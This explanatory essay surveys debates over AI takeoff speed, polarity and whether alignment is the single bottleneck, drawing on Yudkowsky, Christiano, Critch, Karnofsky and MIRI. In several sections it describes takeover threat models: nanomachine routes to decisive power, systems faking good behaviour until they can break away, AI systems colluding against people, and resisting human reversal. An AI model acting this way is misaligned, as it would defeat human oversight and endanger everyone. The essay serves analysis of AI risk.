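# Takeoff speed, polarity and whether one bottleneck dominates AI safety

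## Takeoff speed, polarity and the idea of a bottleneck

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. People in the field agree more about the dangers than about what to do next. Two well-informed people might have read the same papers and accept the same risks, including human extinction and a permanent loss of human control. One might still put nearly everything into alignment research, which aims to make an AI system reliably try to do what its operators want, while the other would spread the effort over a dozen problems, including alignment.

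In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue for the wide spread. Their "grand challenges" include the rights of digital beings, the division of resources beyond Earth, and the use of AI to improve a society's beliefs instead of distorting them. They doubt that many of these will go well unless people prepare, because AI would force decisions faster than human institutions can make them.

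More information does not seem to settle disagreements about AI risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk and about when AI will arrive. Part of the disagreement comes from rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but substantial disagreement remains even when people use the same one. The review defines AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Its account of the disagreement is the reviewers' reading of the field, not a survey result. Ajeya Cotra, a long-time forecaster of AI progress, writes in the blog Planned Obsolescence that she suspects the real dispute is about speed, because many people who worry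 little about extinction expect AGI very soon but expect it to change the physical world very slowly.

Speed here means the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach human level. The two colleagues also disagree about polarity, which is whether one actor or several will hold decisive power once the takeoff is over.

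In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how sudden the change would be. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* in Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention building on the last over decades, while Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate most of its vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). Christiano (2018) made a new case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so somebody will build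 slightly worse AGI first, and even that would transform the world.

### Two ways to measure speed

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. As AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, summarises his scheme, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Neither the start nor the end point is easy to identify.

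Christiano avoids both points by looking at the economy. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A looser version requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output has lately grown by about 3 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. So even a takeoff that Christiano calls slow would include several years of growth far faster than any on record.

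The same events can count as a fast takeoff by one measure and a slow takeoff by the other. Suppose that weaker AI systems spread through offices, laboratories and factories from the start of 2030, and that world output doubles by the end of 2033. Some months later, one laboratory's new system reaches human level and is far beyond it four days later. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's measure, because it took only four days, but slow by Christiano's, because the four-year doubling of output was already complete.

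Bostrom is right about how much time there is to correct a system once it is as capable as its makers, and Christiano is right about how strange the world will already be by then. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* separates the two, treating growth in what AI systems can do as one takeoff and growth in their effect on the world as another.

Yudkowsky objects to the economic test for a related reason. He thinks the most likely outcome is ordinary growth of about 5 per cent a year until an AI system kills everyone, so output statistics would give no warning. They would also be a poor measure of a takeoff that ran for three years inside a few laboratories while regulators and half-built factories held the economy back.

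Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. Suppose that in 2028 AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields make in each calendar year? People with the fast view expect centuries' worth within months or even days, after a burst of software progress that outsiders barely see. People with the slow view think AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, including chipmaking, but they still expect the world to become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or merely to avoid slowing down.

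As a result, the word "slow" is used inconsistently. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing laboratories, calls thirty-six months "a slow case", yet that falls in the middle of Bostrom's moderate range. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* complains that readers take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off. Christiano's position implies nearly the reverse, since he expects weaker systems to transform the world before the strongest ones exist.

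For policy, the useful dividing line between fast and slow takeoff is about a year. The European Union needed more than three years to take its AI Act from proposal to law, and few legislatures or treaty conferences move much faster. A fast takeoff lasts from minutes to about a year, which is too short for institutions to adapt. A slow takeoff takes years, with powerful but weaker systems in wide use before the strongest arrive. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), treats continuity, meaning how smooth progress is, as a separate property, because a very fast takeoff can still follow a predictable curve and a slow one can contain surprises.

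### One winner or several

A takeoff is unipolar if one actor or system holds decisive power afterwards, and multipolar if several do. CeSIA's definition covers "a single AI system or organization", which doesn't distinguish between three different things that can be one or many.

Polarity can refer to the number of developers, AI systems or political blocs behind the developers. A single company might run thousands of agents with different goals, while a dozen companies might all build on the same underlying model and so, in effect, deploy one system with one set of flaws. Four rival laboratories in California look multipolar to an antitrust lawyer, but a defence ministry in another country may see them as one American programme, particularly if Washington can requisition all four.

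Each count matters for a different danger. The risk of war between states depends on the number of blocs, and the pressure to skimp on testing depends mostly on the number of developers. Whether AI systems could bargain among themselves at human expense depends on how many have distinct aims and how well they cooperate, since systems that agreed on everything would behave much like one system. These numbers can also change partway through, for example if a state nationalises its leading companies.

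A lead becomes a unipolar world when it is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it is large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chooses. Cotra describes this advantage as the ability to impose one's will on everyone else, and she ties it to takeoff speed. If a six-month lead in AI translates into a lead of centuries in weapons, the leader probably has a decisive strategic advantage. In a slow takeoff, the same six months might produce only a somewhat better missile.

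*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects bolder versions of the idea. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a military advantage that would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". Others expect a point after which the leader could keep or widen its lead indefinitely. These forecasts rely on analogy, and one compares the sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take control of the world. Historians have long disagreed about whether it lacked the power or the will, which is why the definition needs the clause "if it chooses".

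### Alignment, necessary conditions and the bottleneck

Alignment, in the narrow sense, means making one AI system reliably try to do what its operators want. The term has other senses, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, and the widest mean something like "AI that is good for humanity". Whether alignment is the whole problem depends partly on which sense is used. In the widest sense it is, because AI that is good for humanity would by definition avoid most of the trouble. In the narrow sense, a perfectly aligned system would help its operators design a plague or rig an election if they wanted to. War, misuse and seizure of power then remain separate problems, and the claim that alignment dominates them needs an argument.

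That argument turns on two further terms. A necessary condition is something without which the transition to advanced AI fails, however well everything else goes. The bottleneck is the condition whose improvement would raise the chance of success most. People slide from one to the other, and the step is invalid. Avoiding a nuclear war during the takeoff is very plausibly a necessary condition. Someone who already thinks it 99 per cent likely that the great powers will avoid one has little to gain by working on it, and for that person it is no bottleneck. Conversely, the colleague who would put nearly everything into alignment need not think the other eleven problems unreal. It is enough to think that they will probably go well, or that nobody can do much about them, or that an aligned and very powerful system would clear them up afterwards. (How the chances of several necessary conditions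 combine is a matter of multiplication, with consequences of its own.)

"Improvement" is also ambiguous, because what research can achieve may depend on when people do it. Advocates of a race to AGI, whose reasoning *Against racing to AGI* describes and opposes, argue that alignment research advances mainly when frontier AI does. Results on weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong systems could do alignment research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build a human-level automated researcher to do this. If they are right, a dollar spent on alignment achieves more during a takeoff than before it, provided that the takeoff lasts long enough for anyone to spend it.

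### Speed set against polarity

Two speeds and two polarities make four combinations.

| | One actor or system holds decisive power | Several hold it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** (minutes to about a year) | One laboratory's system takes over its own improvement. Within weeks it outclasses every rival, and whoever controls it, or the system itself, decides what comes next. | Three laboratories reach human level within weeks of one another and race through the following months, none of them far enough ahead to stop the others. |
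| **Slow** (years) | AI remakes the economy over a decade. One country starts two years ahead, keeps its lead, and can finally dictate terms to the rest. | Over a decade many companies and states run strong systems, and governments, armies and markets hand over one decision after another until people no longer steer them. |

The familiar argument covers only two of these cells. In one, a fast takeoff produces a single winner, so the outcome depends entirely on whether the winner's system is aligned. In the other, a slow takeoff leaves many systems in many hands, so many things must go right at once. CeSIA gives the usual reason for this pairing, which is that the first system to make rapid progress could outpace all others, whereas slower progress gives rivals time to catch up. It presents this as a tendency and lists other influences on polarity, such as regulation and how openly researchers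 share their work.

Much of the recent writing concerns slow, multipolar scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critically reviews several of them. Krook foresees a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy that ends at a tipping point. Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, from manipulation by AI assistants to economic instability, that accumulate and weaken a society's resilience until a shock causes it to collapse. These scenarios don't require any single fatal failure, so no single fix is enough to prevent them.

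The other two cells are contested. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives an example of the fast, multipolar one, although its baseline takeoff of 18 months is slightly over the one-year line. In its model, three laboratories compete for a prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. When they race, they put half of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. When they coordinate, they stretch the takeoff to 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. Removing only the contest between them, so that no laboratory gains on a rival by going faster, lowers the chance from 75 to 12 per cent.

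The modellers assumed both the 75 per cent figure and the 40 per cent risk for a world that pauses for a year at the start, so the levels deserve little trust. The model's structure is more interesting, because the outcome in this cell depends heavily on the terms on which the laboratories compete, as well as on alignment. The laboratories also partly choose the length of the takeoff, so the rows of the grid depend on the columns.

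Daniel Kokotajlo makes the best-known argument that a slow takeoff could still be unipolar in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He judges that a great power some 30 years ahead of the rest during the industrial era could have taken over the world. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months, which sounds attainable. But no power got 30 years ahead in the industrial era, and a few months after publishing the piece, Kokotajlo decided that one of its key arguments had an important flaw. He explains the flaw and offers an improved argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The open question is whether any project could stay even four months ahead for long while its rivals copy its products, hire its staff and steal its files.

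## The case that a fast takeoff with one winner leaves one problem, alignment

The classic argument for treating alignment as the single bottleneck starts from a takeoff so fast that a lead of a few months is decisive. Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They spread the argument over many texts, and Yudkowsky dislikes summaries that pick out one main idea. The published version of his September 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo opens with his request that nobody write one. The six steps below are therefore a reconstruction, mostly from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of some forty reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Each step gives a reason not to rely on something other than alignment.

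1. AI outruns human institutions. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, passed everything people had learned about Go after roughly a day of playing against itself. Yudkowsky expects general intelligence to behave similarly, with no natural stop at the human level and no pause in which people can react. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) adds that a machine able to do science has several advantages over people, such as speed and the option of using more computers, and that any one of them would be enough to put it ahead. New laws and public adaptation take years, so whatever saves humanity would have to work without them.

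2. The leading system gains a decisive strategic advantage. In Yudkowsky's minimum scenario, a system with internet access orders custom proteins by email, pays or persuades somebody to mix them, and ends up with microscopic machines that build more machines. After that it doesn't need human industry. The details are open to doubt, but the argument requires only some route to overwhelming power. Defences against weaker AI then count for little, because they would not stop the leading system, and because that system could put down the weaker ones itself.

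3. Rivals set a deadline, and the leader has to act before it. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after one actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. A leader who merely behaves well leaves the disaster to a less careful laboratory. It must use its system to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, an action that Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. How carefully the rivals work stops mattering once the leader has done this.

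4. Nobody gets a second attempt. If a system strong enough for such an act turns out to be misaligned, everyone dies and nobody learns from the mistake. Developers can experiment freely on weaker systems, but some faults appear only in strong ones, such as good behaviour that a system puts on to deceive its makers. People made aircraft safe by investigating crashes and changing the rules. That method is unavailable here, so accident reporting and liability law can't be what saves us.

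5. The system's goals settle the outcome. If nobody can stop the system, the identity and good intentions of its builder make no difference unless the builder managed to align it. A balance of power among several superintelligences is no help either. Yudkowsky expects twenty of them with different goals to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

6. An aligned system lets people solve or postpone everything else. With no rival system on the way, humanity could take as long as it liked over the rights of digital minds or the division of space.

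Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for alignment here. He would accept a system that carries out the pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he says that if anyone survives, somebody solved alignment. The low bar makes the argument harder to dismiss, since it doesn't require perfect machine values. It also weakens the argument's last step, because a system just safe enough to do one job can postpone humanity's other problems but shouldn't be trusted to solve them.

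The Go example is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can quickly and easily play itself millions of times. There is no comparable way to practice running a chip factory or winning a war. Yudkowsky would answer that a much better reasoner needs fewer trials. That may well be right, but AlphaZero isn't evidence for it, because AlphaZero learned from far more games than any human player.

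### Why alignment and not the other conditions

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which Soares posted as So8res (2022), lists about fifteen things that have to go right. A leading organisation must know how to use its system to keep the world from being destroyed, and must be willing to do so. Managers must be able to tell a real alignment solution from a fake one under great time pressure. Staff must not leak the technology or split into factions that carry it elsewhere, and governments must not interfere clumsily. Soares puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 per cent, not counting misuse. He thinks people who had met all the other conditions would probably behave reasonably.

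Soares argues that a list like this need not rule out a single bottleneck, because some items can stand in for others. Good enough technical solutions might make good teamwork or global coordination unnecessary. A laboratory with a reliable alignment method that takes few resources to apply can survive mediocre management, but even the best management can't make up for having no method. This is probably the best reason for putting alignment first.

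But there is one thing that can partly stand in for alignment skill, and that is time. Soares notes that a bigger lead might give a team three years to work out alignment instead of six months. Secrecy and restraint among rivals can lengthen a lead, so they come back in as ways of buying time. Soares also warns against treating the items as independent, because they all depend on how competent humanity is in general. (He judges this from the American response to Covid, and is not encouraged.)

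### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, using self-replicating microscopic machines. He doesn't want anyone to do this. He told Ngo that he had another act in mind, easier to align but just as far outside what politicians would discuss, and that he uses the GPU example only to convey how much power a pivotal act requires.

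Yudkowsky argues that nothing milder would do, because there are no weak pivotal acts. If an act needed no superhuman ability, he reasons, people could carry it out today. A system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop a competitor, such as Facebook's AI laboratory, from finishing its own system six months later.

Ngo proposed a milder candidate, an AI that makes faster progress on alignment than people can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than engineering tiny machines, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo called that a crux of their disagreement. He thought a system could become far better than people at proving theorems, and perhaps at several sciences, without acquiring any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky conceded that if one machine-checkable proof would save the world, a system that had memorised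 a vast number of shallow patterns might be able to supply it safely, but he didn't know of any such proof.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected to the whole plan in two posts. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he argued that the harm starts long before anyone acts. A laboratory that means to sabotage its competitors has to recruit people who are comfortable with sabotage, and those people will find it hard to trust partners or each other. Competitors who hear of the plan will fear for their property and even their safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that one project eventually will if the world lets them all continue, but he denies that the first developer must therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. He argues that a company will have abilities that startle outsiders long before it has AGI, and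 that it can show these to influential sceptics to win their help with regulation. He even thinks humanity should develop devices that disable computer hardware in an emergency, provided that AI companies aren't the ones planning to use them.

His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, separates an outcome from the way it is reached. Critch's example of an outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if many states and companies each built a part of it. Critch thinks the process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece and frightens fewer people.

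Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He suspected that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. In a longer comment, another commenter on the same side distinguished two meanings of "safer". Extra partners and procedures make a careful project less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the delay may make it more likely that a careless project causes one. The commenter compared this to American regulators early in the Covid pandemic, who prevented harm from bad tests by restricting testing and so did much more harm.

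Commenters under the post also debated whether the immune system could work at all. Imprecise detectors would either shut down nearly everything or miss rogue systems, depending on how readily they reacted. Precise detectors would need constant updates to keep up with new kinds of AI, and every update would give attackers a way in. An engineer in the thread explained how careful design could contain much of that danger, but he doubted that anyone could say what a rogue AI looks like in network traffic.

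Critch seems right that a laboratory's intentions matter, because rivals respond to what they think it will do, and a secret plan for sabotage would not stay secret in an industry whose staff change employers so often. Yudkowsky seems right that any arrangement that reliably stops every dangerous project will be intrusive, whoever runs it. The rest of their disagreement is partly about temperament and partly about forecasts. People who expect many small improvements to add up will favour processes, while people who are nearly certain of doom will take gambles that others find reckless. The choice matters a great deal for the single-bottleneck argument. If stopping dangerous projects takes a process, then treaties, secure networks and persuadable governments are all necessary again, and an aligned system in one laboratory isn't enough.

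### Whether the winner would use its advantage

Even a laboratory with an aligned system might do nothing. Yudkowsky distinguishes two targets for alignment. Developers could aim for a system that wants what humanity would want after full reflection, and then let it act without supervision. Or they could aim for a corrigible system, one that doesn't share all human values but lets people correct it and switch it off. He considers both unworkable on a first attempt, though corrigibility slightly less so. But a corrigible system waits for its operators to decide. If that is the kind of alignment people achieve, the system's goals no longer settle the outcome, and success also depends on the judgement and nerve of whoever gives the orders. (Those operators might also use the system to seize power for themselves, which is a separate danger.)

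Suppose the takeoff lasts a few years and the first developer's system faithfully follows instructions. The system can't yet build swarms of tiny machines, so stopping rival developers would mean hacking into their projects, wrecking them, and then watching the whole world for new ones. The attempt could fail, or provoke a nuclear war. Company executives might well refuse to try. A government would be more willing, but its attack on another state's laboratories would be more likely to escalate. So nobody acts, and more and more people get systems that can improve themselves. Eventually one of them tells a system to hide, build up its strength and take over, and the result is a catastrophe even though every developer solved alignment.

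This story seems contradictory. If whoever attacks first wins, a pivotal act should be easy for the first developer, because a pivotal act is a successful first attack. If a pivotal act is too hard, an attacker who strikes later shouldn't be able to win either.

The contradiction mostly disappears once we consider how much harm each side would accept. A cautious developer needs a way to stop its rivals that leaves the world intact, while a ruthless attacker may accept millions of deaths, or a ruined planet that it can rebuild from. The same technology can therefore be enough for the attacker but useless to the cautious developer. Waiting doesn't help the developer, because its rivals grow stronger and stopping them would kill more people. As an invented example, if three groups hold such systems and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of launching an attack, the chance of at least one attack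 within five years is about 26 per cent. With ten groups it is about 64 per cent.

There are political ways out. While only a few groups have powerful systems, they could agree to stop everyone else together, and their systems might help them find terms that all could accept. Nine states have nuclear weapons today and have not destroyed one another, although AI may spread much further than nuclear weapons have, and may offer a chance of victory without retaliation. A takeoff lasting years would also give the public time to notice and demand action, so it is wrong to assume that governments would do nothing. But all of these solutions require more than alignment. The claim that alignment settles everything holds best where the winner's lead is so large that it can stop its rivals easily and without bloodshed. In other cases, once alignment was solved, the bottleneck would be who else gets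 a powerful system.

### From solving alignment to halting development

MIRI still makes this argument but now draws the opposite practical conclusion. It began in 2000 with the aim of building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and in 2017 it moved to new research that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this newer research had "largely failed".

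In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over its research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. Failing that, it wanted an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if governments later decided to. MIRI didn't claim this plan was likely to work, only that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

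The change came partly from lower hopes for research and partly from higher hopes for politics. GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and the public had taken the idea of extinction more seriously than they had predicted. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the same two shifts and added that a halt would have to last "a very long time". In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) said the aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares stated the reasoning in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

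Alignment is still the bottleneck in this picture, because everything else depends on solving it. But MIRI no longer expects to solve it in the time available, so the task is now to gain more time. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people should attempt alignment with their present abilities. They would rather humanity first find ways to raise human intelligence, then leave the problem to the smarter people who result.

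The new plan brings back much of what the six steps set aside. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that restraint by the leading companies only delays catastrophe unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide. MIRI now aims for such a stop, which requires that rival states agree to it, that inspectors can find hidden computing centres, and that the agreement survives changes of government. Companies probably won't stop by themselves, and *AI Ethics*, a teaching resource from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, attributes this to ordinary psychology. AI scientists and investors can easily picture the jobs and money they would lose by pausing or by letting a competitor get there first, but they find it much harder to picture a takeover by a kind of machine that nobody has built.

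Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at MIRI, did not agree with the change. She thought research remained the institute's main strength in the longer run, especially research that could support safety standards, and she did not expect much regulation within one to three years. In the comments on the announcement, one reader questioned its pessimism. The reader argued that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem couldn't be solved in time. Another worried that if alignment research appeared to succeed, MIRI would lose its credibility on every other AI risk. A commenter defending MIRI replied that its case did not rest entirely on alignment being too hard to solve in time, but added that without that premise they would be much less keen on government intervention.

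## The case that a slow takeoff with many systems leaves many conditions

The single-bottleneck argument depends on one developer getting far enough ahead to stop all the others. If the takeoff instead lasts ten years and a dozen companies stay roughly level, none of them can carry out a pivotal act. A company that solves alignment makes only its own systems safe, so everyone's safety still depends on what the other eleven do.

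Each of those companies has to choose to use whatever alignment methods exist, despite the alignment tax, which is the extra expense, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one. A company with a long lead can accept that tax, but one whose rivals are a month behind may lose customers and investors by doing so, which puts the firms that behave best at a disadvantage. Weaker systems also matter more, because criminals and armies have years to use them before the strongest ones arrive. Institutions matter more too, because ten years is long enough for legislatures to pass good or bad laws, or to become dependent on the systems they meant to regulate.

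The table below combines conditions from several writers. The last column matters because a single winner could in principle deal with most of these problems itself, whereas in a slow takeoff with many systems, different people would have to deal with each one.

| Condition | Failure it prevents | Who has to deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods that work | Systems pursue aims of their own, or aims that only resemble what their operators want. | Researchers |
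| Adoption by every capable developer | A company skips a known method to save time and releases a dangerous system. | Every developer, including latecomers |
| Coordination between developers | Each one speeds up for fear of the others. | Companies, governments and competition authorities |
| Limits on misuse | An obedient system helps its owner make a plague or stage a coup. | Developers, cloud providers and police |
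| Workable defence | One attacker who slips through does damage that nobody can repair. | Security engineers, armies and health services |
| Peaceful relations between systems | Two loyal systems, each serving its owner, escalate a dispute into a war. | Governments and system designers |
| Lasting human bargaining power | Nobody attacks anyone, but institutions stop needing people and stop serving them. | Voters and legislators |

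These conditions are linked, as are those on Soares's list of things that must go right. A reliable way to read a system's real aims would help developers reject bad systems and would make a treaty easier to check. An alignment method with no drawbacks for developers would solve most of the adoption problem. Good defences could make up for a few reckless companies, although people dispute how good defences can get. But better alignment would not limit misuse.

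### The minefield

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, compares developers to people racing across a minefield where a single mine could kill them all. A developer who goes too fast may set one off, and one who goes too slowly may let a less careful rival do it. Karnofsky hopes that the cautious developers will always have enough power between them to contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from releasing a misaligned system or by stopping that system from causing a catastrophe. Cautious developers therefore can't stop building, because they would soon lack the power to contain the others.

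Much of what he asks of them goes beyond making their own systems safe. He wants them to measure how dangerous AI systems are and show rivals the results, and to look for deals or even mergers that would end a race. They should publish safety methods but guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them has the model. They should also support governments that watch for reckless projects. Once they are confident in a system, they should release it quickly so that it can find security holes before hostile systems do and compete for the money and allies that a rogue system would need.

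Karnofsky doubts that commercial incentives will produce all this. Few businesses protect themselves against foreign intelligence services. Developers also train systems by penalising the bad behaviour they see, which may produce a system that behaves well only while somebody could stop it. Customers would be quite happy with such a system. Even if a safe system took only about 10 per cent more effort than a dangerous one, he would find that nerve-racking, because so many developers could decide to skip the extra work.

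The race may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives five requirements for such a trap: there are several independent actors, their choices harm one another, each gains by defecting whatever the others do, all prefer general restraint to general defection, and an agreement is difficult to enforce. He concludes that AI development meets all five and will be harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were. The paper is preliminary, and its main test case is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But countries already at war have far less reason to hold back than companies do.

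Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, rejected the prisoner's dilemma account in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, published as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He denied that everyone in the race wants to slow down but feels forced to keep going. If he is right, the shared preference for restraint is the doubtful item in Dasdan's list, and the remedy changes. Companies that all want to slow down mainly need a way to check one another's promises, which inspectors could provide. If several want to go fast, there is no promise to check, and somebody has to change their minds or overrule them.

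### Getting what people can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require a coup. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly, because a system can try an enormous number of strategies and keep those that succeed. For example, it can find the message that makes Bob vote for Alice. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants is much harder, because nobody can test the outcome thousands of times.

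People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure, and Christiano expects AI to widen the gap. In his scenario, companies that use AI to maximise profit end up manipulating their customers and capturing their regulators. Investors own increasingly valuable shares, but their advisers only make them feel they are affecting the world. Police keep reported crime low by hiding their failures and discouraging complaints.

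For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for human reasoning to repair, so people hand the repair work to other systems, which also pursue measurable targets. A country that puts on the brakes falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile most people really are getting richer, and thoughtful observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, so there may never be a day on which everyone agrees that it has. (The second half of the essay adds a more violent danger, in which systems that seek influence behave well until a war or natural disaster gives many of them the chance to break away at once.)

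On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people couldn't undo this later. Once they have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no one else to do it. Those employees could also stop anyone who tried to reverse the arrangement, and almost all of them would want to.

Christiano presents this story as what happens if people fail to solve alignment in the narrow sense. A police system that hides crimes from the public, for example, isn't trying to do what the public wants. One missing condition is therefore enough to produce the whole story, even though it sounds like a case for many conditions. Christiano expects much the same problems in a faster takeoff, but inside one laboratory instead of across the world, so the length of the takeoff changes how the failure looks more than it changes the cause.

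### Many people and many systems

Andrew Critch, the critic of pivotal acts, thinks that a world could solve alignment in this sense and still fail. He and the computer scientist David Krueger laid the groundwork for this view in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They call an AI technology prepotent if releasing it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. They avoid the word superintelligence because a technology could be prepotent without being smarter than people at everything. Similarly, a virus can kill a much larger organism by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

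Critch and Krueger accept that research can start with one person and one system, where the person needs to understand the system, instruct it, and regain control if it malfunctions. But once one person can delegate a task to a machine, others will copy the technique, and soon many such machines will be affecting one another. An AI technology powerful enough to endanger everyone will also attract governments, companies and citizens who want a say in how it is used. The problem then involves many people who want different things and many systems acting for them.

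They list several mistakes that could lead to human extinction. Developers might fail to coordinate, or might not recognise that a system is prepotent until they have released it. They might give it goals that they don't realise are wrong. Someone might release a system known to be dangerous, deliberately or by accident. Better alignment methods would help most with preventing wrong goals and rather less with the other mistakes.

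*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures among interacting AI systems into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when systems share a goal but get in one another's way, and conflict happens when their goals differ. Collusion happens when systems cooperate in ways that harm people, as when rival sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices high. Collusion complicates the sixth condition in the table, because people need AI systems to cooperate well enough to avoid wars but not so well that they combine against their owners. Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences to combine in this way.

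Being mostly aligned does not guarantee peace either. For example, two systems might each give 90 per cent of their weight to human welfare and 10 per cent to controlling resources. If their training taught them to choose the best response to a rival's behaviour, they might settle into a ruthless contest that leaves the planet uninhabitable, although each cares mostly about people. A good objection is that systems this capable should be able to strike a bargain, since a system that bargains badly would also be poor at acquiring resources.

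### The production web

In 2021 Critch turned these worries into a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Software companies use it to build management assistants, which study a firm's accounts, messages and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the assistants can do almost all of a manager's work. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so most firms automate, and some replace even their chief executives.

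The most automated firms make deals fastest, and increasingly they deal with one another. Mines, builders, utilities and robotic factories form what Critch calls the production web, a network that needs nothing from firms outside it. One firm adapts the software to do engineering, including improvements to the management software itself. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous payoffs. Banks with human managers are too slow for the web, so its firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace the money.

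The web sells excellent goods at very low prices, so it is hard to prove in court that it harms consumers. Directors can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is badly wrong, the web's facilities are well defended and people depend on them for daily needs. Production continues, using up farmland, drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air, until people can't survive.

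Critch gives several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but a few countries relax their rules to attract the web's firms. Those countries boom, and the others either copy them or lose importance. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce drives the outcome, no matter who carries out the individual steps.

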